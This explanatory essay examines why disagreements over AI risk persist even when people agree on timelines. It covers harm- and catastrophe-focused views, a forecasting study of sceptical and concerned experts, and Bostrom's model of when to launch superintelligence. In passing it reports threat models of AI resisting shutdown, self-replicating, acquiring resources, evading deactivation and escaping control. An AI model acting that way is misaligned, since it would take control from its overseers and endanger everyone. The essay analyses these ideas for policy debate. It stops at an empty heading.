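# Normative disagreements over AI risk that survive agreement on timelines

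## The two views and what agreement on dates leaves open

People who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which dangers should take priority. On the harm-focused view, policy should prioritize harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination by automated decision systems, mass surveillance and killings in war. On the catastrophe-focused view, it should prioritize preventing AI from killing or disempowering very large numbers of people. Someone can hold either view and still think the other kind of harm is serious.

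For years, the disagreement over AI risk was partly about the distant future. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and until about 2021 the best-known timelines ran to decades. Writers who wanted governments to prepare for a catastrophe often appealed to the generations who would never live if it happened, and their critics replied that living people should come before hypothetical ones. Many researchers now expect the decisive advances within years. If they are right, the victims would be people alive now, and the two sides no longer have to settle how much future generations matter. They still disagree, partly about facts and partly about normative questions, which concern what people value and what they owe to one another.

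### Who holds the two views

Some of the best-known people who hold the catastrophe-focused view have built AI systems themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes his claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes an earlier remark in which Hinton called machines smarter than people "a more serious threat to humanity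 than bias and discrimination", but added that these problems "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

The Nation printed Coxon's warning and replied that "AI is being used right now to cause enormous suffering." Its main example is Lavender, a tool the Israeli military used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. By his account, the software did what its users wanted. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper and then founded her own research institute, made a related complaint to CNN. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her complaint that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between states leaves discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies in the background. Meredith Whittaker, another critic of the industry, dismissed the risk of extinction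 as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) gives a fuller statement from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, whose programme is to assess effects on fundamental rights, investigate particular uses of AI and give affected communities a say.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) rejects the stereotypes that sort people into two camps, usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In these stereotypes, the ethics camp worries about bias and inequality, sees society as the source of the problem and thinks the claims for AI are overblown, while the safety camp worries about extinction, sees a technical problem and believes the claims. Real people mix these positions. They also disagree about matters neither stereotype covers, such as whether developers should publish powerful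 models openly and whether AI companies hold too much power for a democracy.

Arguments made in 2026 support Bristow and colleagues, most clearly on the political left. In The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), longtime social justice activists object to surveillance and to employers' growing power over workers. They also warn of uncontrollable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) and demand a halt to new computing capacity for the largest models. In the socialist magazine Jacobin, Richard Seymour wrote that exaggerated threats serve as hype for the companies, and Leigh Phillips replied in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the left must not ignore the dangers. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI, thinks Coxon is wrong about the timing, but Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers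 From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling the account "disconcerting (and plausible)". Even AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously.

The labels also don't mark a natural boundary between fields of research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that "AI safety" should cover all work on reducing harm from AI, whether that harm is biased hiring or war, and that researchers should judge each project on its merits. That would remove a needless division, but someone with a limited budget would still have to decide which project to fund.

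### The argument from near dates

*"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), is the clearest early statement of the idea that near dates should settle the disagreement. Alexander was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them defended work on AI risk through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. Alexander thought this argument was unnecessary. A leading forecast at the time gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He wrote that, on that timeline, AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know".

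The argument is that a catastrophe may come within the lifetimes of most people now living and, if it comes, will kill them. Almost every moral view counts killing living people as very bad, including the person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. So one can care about the catastrophe without deciding whether a benefit matters less the later it arrives, or whether people who may never be born have any claim. Alexander expected objections to move to a question he thought more useful: "is there really a high chance we're all going to die soon?"

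A pseudonymous post of the same year, *My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk*, quantified this. Its author, a 23-year-old man in Britain, combined the forecast that Alexander used with a second report's estimate that advanced AI, once built, carries a 7.9% risk of existential catastrophe. He calculated that over thirty years he had a 3.7% chance of dying from AI and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else, so AI made up 41% of his risk of dying young. A reader found an error that slightly inflated the figure, and made the better objection that any cause able to kill the young will look large once one assumes a death at a young age. The post's main claim, that concern about AI risk follows from "common sense morality, so long as you buy a few empirical beliefs", does not depend on the 41%.

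Forecast dates have since moved much closer. In 2024 Häggström reported that timelines were now often under ten years, and he proposed dropping the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for the two sets of issues. Late in 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that "Superintelligence is arriving", and Hinton gave the US Congress "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are individuals' judgements, and Marcus and others doubt such dates. For anyone who accepts them, the dates also remove a technical weakness in the argument. A person-affecting stance gives a catastrophe less weight the later it comes, because more of the people alive today will have died by then. This reduction is large over a century but small over five years.

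*X-risk mitigation does actually require longtermism* points out that this argument works for extinction but much less well for other existential risks. Suppose AI helped lock in a poor set of values permanently, while everyone alive went on living tolerably. Most of the loss would fall on later generations, so even near dates would give someone with a person-affecting view little reason to worry. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, raised a different difficulty in reply to Alexander. People who care only about their own generation may judge the danger small compared with how much a well-behaved superintelligence could do for them, and press for AI to come faster.

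If the dates are near, a catastrophe matters a great deal even to someone who disregards future people. People can still disagree, for quite different reasons, about whether preventing it should come before other work.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

Bristow and colleagues trace the real differences to two main sources. People assign very different odds to AI escaping control, and, independently of that, they hold different values. Some want to protect the greatest number of people, while others give extra weight to the worst off or want burdens shared more equally. Disagreements about the odds are easy to mistake for disagreements about values, since both lead to the same disputes over money and attention.

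People disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Hinton has put the chance at 10–20%. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a system could do without humanity only after mining, shipping, power generation and much else had been automated, and each of those steps would give people a chance to intervene. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* rejects such estimates and describes the risk as "completely unquantifiable". If so, no single probability fits the risk, which could still be large. Evidence alone cannot determine how cautious to be under this kind of uncertainty, known as ambiguity.

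People who agree on the odds may still disagree about whether anything would help. In the discussion under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), one contributor calculated that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion, or about $3,000 a life, would save living people more cheaply than the best global health charities. He guessed that the first point might cost only $10 billion and the next $100 billion or more. Another contributor used a published estimate for preventing pandemics, $250 billion for a 1% cut in a 3% risk, and got roughly $104,000 a life. Both calculations count only people alive today. The results differ by a factor of about 35 because of different assumptions about the size of the danger and how much money reduces it, not because of different values.

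Many holders of the harm-focused view also make a factual assumption, that attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, cites two preliminary studies that suggest otherwise. In one, work on AI ethics gained attention and resources during the months after extinction warnings filled the news in 2023. In the other, an experiment, reading about AI safety made people more willing to support action on present harms. He does not regard the evidence as conclusive, and the rise in 2023 had other possible causes, such as the release of GPT-4.

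If two people would still choose differently after agreeing on the date, the odds and the effect of each measure, they disagree about values. Otherwise, their disagreement was about facts, and better evidence could in principle resolve it.

The test separates some of the writers above who seem to be on the same side. Richards and colleagues say that some research on extinction is worthwhile and that certain developments, such as a fully automated economy, would show when the risk deserved priority. If they accepted Hinton's odds, much of their argument would no longer hold. Loi and colleagues would be harder to persuade. They object to letting a tiny probability, multiplied by endless future generations, outweigh everything else, and counting only living people largely answers that objection. But they also hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights, and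 this objection applies whatever the date or the odds. They also dispute the facts, refusing to treat superintelligence as a given, so their document contains both kinds of disagreement.

A contributor to *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?* puts the chance of extinction from AI at between 1% and 5% over thirty years, leans towards person-affecting views and does not prioritise AI safety. This case is more puzzling because even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, all among people alive today if the catastrophe came soon. Setting future people aside cannot by itself explain the choice, so the contributor either doubts that the available measures work or is guided by some other value.

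For some critics, measuring risk is part of the dispute. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) distinguishes evaluating a particular risk from what it calls the politics of risk, which covers whose worries are heard and who gains when the public discusses one danger rather than another. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about these political questions.

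### The fund example

An invented case makes the test concrete. A fund can pay for one of two programmes, which cost the same.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | 100 million users of a service | All 8 billion people alive |
| Effect | Prevents 1,000 deaths for certain | Lowers the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 100,000 |
| Lives saved in expectation | 1,000 | 80,000 |

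All the numbers are invented, and nobody has measured an effect like Programme B's. Its reduction in extinction risk is absolute, such as from 5% to 4.999%. Multiplying 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000 gives 80,000 lives saved, an average over many imagined repetitions of the choice. In any single run, Programme B either prevents extinction or, far more probably, saves nobody. In both programmes, the deaths at stake would occur within the same few years and among people now alive. Each user of the service gains equally from either programme, because 1,000 deaths among 100 million people is also a risk of 1 in 100,000.

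Alexander made a similar calculation, valuing a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse at 7,000 lives, or about $30 million spent through effective charities. He doubted that such choices arise in practice, partly because nobody can reliably calculate probabilities so small. That is a fair objection for real budgets, but the fund example stipulates the figures so that a disagreement over them is not mistaken for a disagreement over values. Programme B leads by 80 to 1 even without counting descendants, so a person who accepts the figures and still prefers Programme A must have some other reason.

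Several value disputes could supply one, or could divide people over the policies that a programme like B would need:

- If the 1 in 100,000 were only a guess within a wide range, some people would prefer the programme whose effect they know.
- Living people also stand to gain from advanced AI, and they disagree about how much risk of death is worth running for longer or better lives.
- Contractualists, who ask whether an act is justifiable to each affected person taken singly, may deny that small benefits to billions add up to outweigh the death of one.
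- Someone whom an automated system has already wronged may have a claim to repair that comes before anyone's protection against a future loss.
- People differ over whether a death that somebody intended, or recklessly risked, is worse than one that nobody foresaw.
- The right to set the agenda has been in contention at least since 2023, when AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
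- Measures against catastrophe may require companies to monitor their users or may leave fewer companies in the market, and there is no agreement on how much liberty or competition safety is worth.

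## A forecasting study of worried and sceptical experts

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to debate for two months whether AI would destroy humanity. Half thought this a serious possibility and half thought it very unlikely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started, although both expected very capable AI this century. The results bear on whether agreeing on timelines leads people to agree on the danger, and on how much of the dispute is factual.

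### Who took part and how they debated

The study followed a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about extinction before, and that they needed more than a couple of months to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

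The institute designed the new study partly to test that explanation. It recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. It also sought eleven people likely to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

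The debate ran for eight weeks on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read essays that make the case for concern and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. In a closing survey, members of each group described the other side's best arguments much as that side did. A few people still complained of misunderstandings, but ignorance of the arguments probably does not explain the result.

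The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six credited events outside the study. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected. The debate itself therefore probably changed forecasts less than the medians suggest.

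### Agreement that powerful AI will come

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

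The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups' forecasts of its arrival by 2100 differed by two percentage points, but their forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of this gap. Some sceptics thought AI might kill a great many people but not nearly everyone, and the gap narrows to a factor of 32 when the threshold is the death of 60% of humanity.

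People can therefore agree that powerful AI is coming and still disagree greatly about whether it will kill them. The agreement was loose, though, because "by 2100" covered 77 years, and the last two rows of the table show that the groups expected very different things to happen in that time. Three of the eleven sceptics thought AI would never displace humans as the main force. Others expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars, or expected robots to lag behind software. The median sceptic also saw a 20.4% chance that people would build powerful AI and then not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

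The two groups never agreed on a near date, so the study can't directly show whether such agreement would settle their dispute. But the sceptics had other doubts that would remain even if they expected advanced AI sooner. They saw no strong reason why an AI would acquire goals that led it to kill people, thought killing everyone would be very hard, and expected governments and developers to react to early signs of danger. The concerned group replied that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that competition would make developers careless.

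The groups' forecasts were closer for a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in human well-being. The median probability of at least one of these was 40% among concerned participants and 30% among sceptics. Concerned participants placed most of the risk before 2100 (35%) and very little after that, while the sceptics' medians were 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after it (medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole).

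The concerned group's forecasts place most of the danger within the lifetimes of people now living or of their children, while the sceptics' forecasts imply that most of the victims would be born long after everyone alive today has died. A sceptic who takes the person-affecting stance therefore has much less reason to act than one who counts all generations equally. The choice between those stances matters far less in the concerned group.

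### How much the best cruxes explained

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, the study's term for questions about the near future whose answers would change a person's forecast of catastrophe. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four more for forecasts of about an hour each. All but one would have an answer by 2030.

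For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be after a "yes". The researchers then calculated the forecast after a "no", since the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the person's present forecast. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance, thinks a "yes" is 35% likely, and would raise her forecast to 28% after a "yes". Her forecast after a "no" must then be about 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20. A question is a good crux only if both answers are reasonably likely and learning the answer would change the forecast a lot.

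The crux that would most reduce disagreement between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. This crux would also remove the most disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

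The pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, show how it works:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a "no" would narrow it. Blake thought a "yes" 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the gap after each answer by that answer's combined probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

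The 5% figure describes one question at a time, so it does not measure how much of the dispute is factual and how much is about values. Nobody estimated what effect several surprising answers would have together. A sceptic can expect to move only so far, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance of later putting it above 1%. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering two incidents in which AI killed growing numbers of people, their median forecast of catastrophe after such incidents was 37%, but it was 17% when they spent an hour.

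One question would have widened the gap: whether at least three of five named researchers in alignment (the attempt to make AI pursue the goals people intend) would halve their own estimates of the danger by 2030. If they did, the concerned median would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. One explained that these researchers think so differently that their change of mind would not by itself be a reason to follow them. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

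### Where the burden of proof lies

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out within decades. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely alongside something cleverer than themselves, given that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

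The choice of starting point can produce almost any forecast. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. If a hypothetical list has ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all ten occur is about 0.1%. That is the chance of extinction if extinction requires all ten steps, or the chance of survival if survival does.

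This is mainly a disagreement about how to reason from thin evidence, so it belongs with the disputes over fact, though new facts may be slow to resolve it. It becomes a question of value when somebody has to act before it is resolved. A government that waits for proof of danger risks acting too late, one that demands proof of safety may hold back something useful and harmless, and two people with identical forecasts can disagree about which mistake is worse.

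The study did not measure how participants weighed those mistakes, but some volunteered an opinion. Blake thought policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Another sceptic called a 1% risk high. When asked for the best arguments on the concerned side, sceptics mentioned caution about unlikely but terrible outcomes much more often than the concerned participants did. These remarks come from only a few people, but they suggest that a huge difference in forecasts can go with a fairly small difference over what to do.

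In the fund example, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that Programme B works as described, which would be a disagreement of fact. Programme B lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.001 percentage points. That is one part in 20,000 of the total risk up to 2100 if the concerned group's estimate of 20% is right, but one part in 120 if the sceptics' 0.12% is right, which is a lot to expect from a single programme.

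These results don't show that the sceptics hold the harm-focused view. The journalist Dylan Matthews (2024) pointed out in Vox that the study dealt with extinction or something close to it, while AI systems already show racial and gender bias and fail people who rely on them. A person could share the sceptics' forecasts without thinking those harms should come first. The institute also chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so the size of the original gap doesn't show how opinion is divided among experts generally.

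After dozens of hours of organised argument, the experts still disagreed about probabilities almost as much as before, and the recruiting did not determine how little they would move. The length of a dispute over AI risk is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that the two sides hold different values.

### When the forecasts can be checked

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reported the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The forecasts were two years old by then, so the study cannot show whether the two groups have moved closer to agreement since.

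Most of the crux questions resolve in 2030, when it should be clear which group made better short-run forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that success should increase trust in the same group's forecasts for 2100.

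## Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people alive now

Even if the sceptics and the concerned participants agreed on the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, they would still have to decide how high a chance is worth accepting. As MacAskill pointed out, people who care only about their own generation may want superintelligence sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk such people should accept and how long they should wait.

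Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning about existential risk, and his earlier papers relied heavily on the vast number of people who might live in the future. His 2026 calculation takes the person-affecting stance, counting only people alive now. It excludes a child born next year, even though a failed launch of superintelligence would kill that child too. Bostrom responds to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by writing that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

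### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model allows two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes the average person will live another 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. This gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

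Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%.

Much of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be two thirds. Even one third is well above the concerned group's median forecast of a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If that figure were the risk of a launch, both groups of forecasters could expect to live longer by going ahead.

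One critic pointed out that the same arithmetic would favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that a risk below the limit is not necessarily acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even when the expected numbers are the same.

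### How long to wait

Safety research could lower the risk during a delay, but if people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5% of them die in each year of delay and miss whatever a successful launch would have brought them.

Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. Deaths during that year lower the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch by only a little over 1 point, since half of those who die would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years, the risk is down to about 19%. Another year of waiting would cut it by about 2 points, but deaths during that year would lower the chance of living to see a successful launch by about the same amount, so this is the best time to launch.

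In symbols, that moment arrives when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 when a tenth disappears each year).

Under the formula, launching early is best if safety work is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. With no progress at all, an immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk. Long waits are best at intermediate speeds, mostly when the initial risk is high.

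Bostrom then discounts future years of life. At a rate of 3%, a year counts about 3% less for each year that one must wait for it, so distant centuries count for almost nothing. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 undiscounted years, compared with 18 for a life expectancy of 40. Because the longer life is now worth less than twice as much as the current one, instead of 35 times as much, people should be more careful with the years they already have.

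Next he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, which makes people more impatient. If the improvement is large enough, discounting itself becomes a reason to hurry, since delay postpones the better life. Finally he assumes that each extra year is worth less than the one before, so ten more years matter more to someone who would die at 30 than to someone who would live to 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from research in health economics. A more cautious person might also give extra weight to the worst outcome because it is the worst.

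The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the limits in the second column follow from its formulas. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
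| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years diminish in value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the last column, whether people should launch immediately or wait 29 years depends on whether they discount the future, even if they agree about the danger and the pace of safety work and care only about the living. How good life would be after a success is partly a question of fact, but whether a year of life in the 23rd century counts for less than a year now is a question of value.

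The calculation so far has used a steady rate of safety progress. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have built the system and before they release it widely, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, then much more slowly. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. It ends when the 25% period does, with the risk at about 20%.

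If developers could also shorten the first five years, the best policy in the model would be to skip them altogether. Developers would build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%, accepting six more percentage points of risk to launch five years sooner. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version with safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

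### Why the old, the sick and the poor should want it sooner

People alive now have conflicting interests in the launch date, which can't be seen from an average of 40 years left. With the same 50% risk falling by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic formula implies that a person with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and a person with sixty years left nearly thirteen years. The old and the sick may not live to see a safer launch. People whose lives are poor or miserable lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

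Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If the old, the sick and the poor are the worst off, giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay before building superintelligence. Concern for the worst off is often a reason to hold the harm-focused view, but in this calculation it favours building it sooner.

This depends on who counts as badly off. Someone with few years left seems unfortunate, which favours the old. But one could also hold that a person who has reached seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would give the young the stronger claim and make the best wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one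 month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it can't show whether a ninth decade matters as much morally as a third.

The argument also depends on the poor sharing in the benefits. In the model, a successful launch gives everyone the longer life, and Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country would gain more than others. Someone who never received the new medicine would face the launch's risk of death and gain no extra years.

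*Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary, describes Western politics as something of a gerontocracy, whose old leaders would have an extra incentive to rush once AI began to produce promising medical results.

### Children, and the survival of humanity

Most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, so a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that a young person with time to wait may want an earlier launch for the sake of ageing parents. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

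That answer covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model has no place for his concern for future generations. The short commentary similarly objects that Bostrom discounts how much people want the human species to continue, apart from their own families. It adds that some outcomes, such as permanent rule by one's worst enemies, might be worse than extinction.

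Bostrom told critics that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis that also counts people who may be born later. He also doubted that the wish is strong in practice, because governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations and care little even about living foreigners. But a person can give future people much less weight than the living and still care a great deal whether any future people exist.

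Even a modest wish of this kind changes the result. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the basic model, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, that sacrifice extends the wait from 9.4 years to about 19.6 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

This objection is compatible with the person-affecting stance, which concerns whose interests count and leaves open what those interests are. Bostrom's model adds the assumption that a person's interests consist of quality-adjusted years of life. But if it's bad for living people when their deepest hopes come to nothing, then extinction harms them in a way that lost years don't measure.

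### Consent

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a launch would put everyone at risk of death without their consent. Häggström suspects that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He offers no survey evidence, and the answer might vary a great deal with age and health.

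One possible reply is that people misjudge their own interests, and Bostrom notes that what they say they want may differ from what would benefit them. Häggström calls a launch on those grounds paternalism. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he admits may be too much, so he proposes that developers must get the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before they build superintelligence.

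A majority vote would give the decision far more legitimacy than a company's choice, but it is weaker than consent. Patients can't vote to make another patient have an operation. The minority would still face a risk of death they had refused, and contractualists would ask whether each of them has a claim against being exposed to it.

Defenders of faster development answer that nobody consents to a pause either. If a government blocks research that would have cured a patient's cancer, they argue, it harms the patient much as it would by stopping a surgeon from operating. Their opponents see a moral difference between killing people, as a company would if its system killed everyone, and failing to rescue them, which is at most what a government does when it delays an unproven cure. Someone who accepts that difference can think it wrong to launch a system even if the launch would raise everyone's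 life expectancy. Bostrom's calculation cannot settle this disagreement, because it covers what would benefit people and leaves out who may take the gamble on their behalf.

### Medicine without superintelligence

Some critics deny that superintelligence and death within a few decades are the only options. They argue that ordinary research, or AI systems built only for medicine, might slow ageing, so people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence.

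Bostrom accepts this logic, writing that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. He also tests a case in which deaths before the launch fall to the low level he expects from superintelligence. Pauses then become only slightly longer at a 3% discount rate, but much longer at 1.5% if the initial risk is high.

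His critics reply that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he models the pace of safety work in detail. His main results hold the death rate constant, which assumes that no breakthrough happens. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to have any pause as late as possible. This part of the dispute is factual, and progress in medicine could resolve it.

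### One component of a moral view

Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of a launch, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development might move to military programmes or less careful countries, or a temporary halt might become permanent.

Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer objections to the reckless conclusion by saying he was only following one perspective to see where it led. Häggström thinks authors are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the person-affecting analysis is available now and the one that counts future generations may come too late. He worries in particular about the paper's effect on Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who already wants to move fast.

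In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom said that he does not regard the person-affecting stance as correct on its own, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view and that it is useful to examine the components separately. He did the same in his earlier papers for the opposite stance, which he considers even further from how governments decide. That is a reasonable defence of the method, and the paper's title does mention existing people. But he also states in the paper, without qualification, that surgery is the right comparison for developing superintelligence, and a hurried reader could easily forget that this comparison depends on the person-affecting stance.

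### Why concern for contemporaries settles so little

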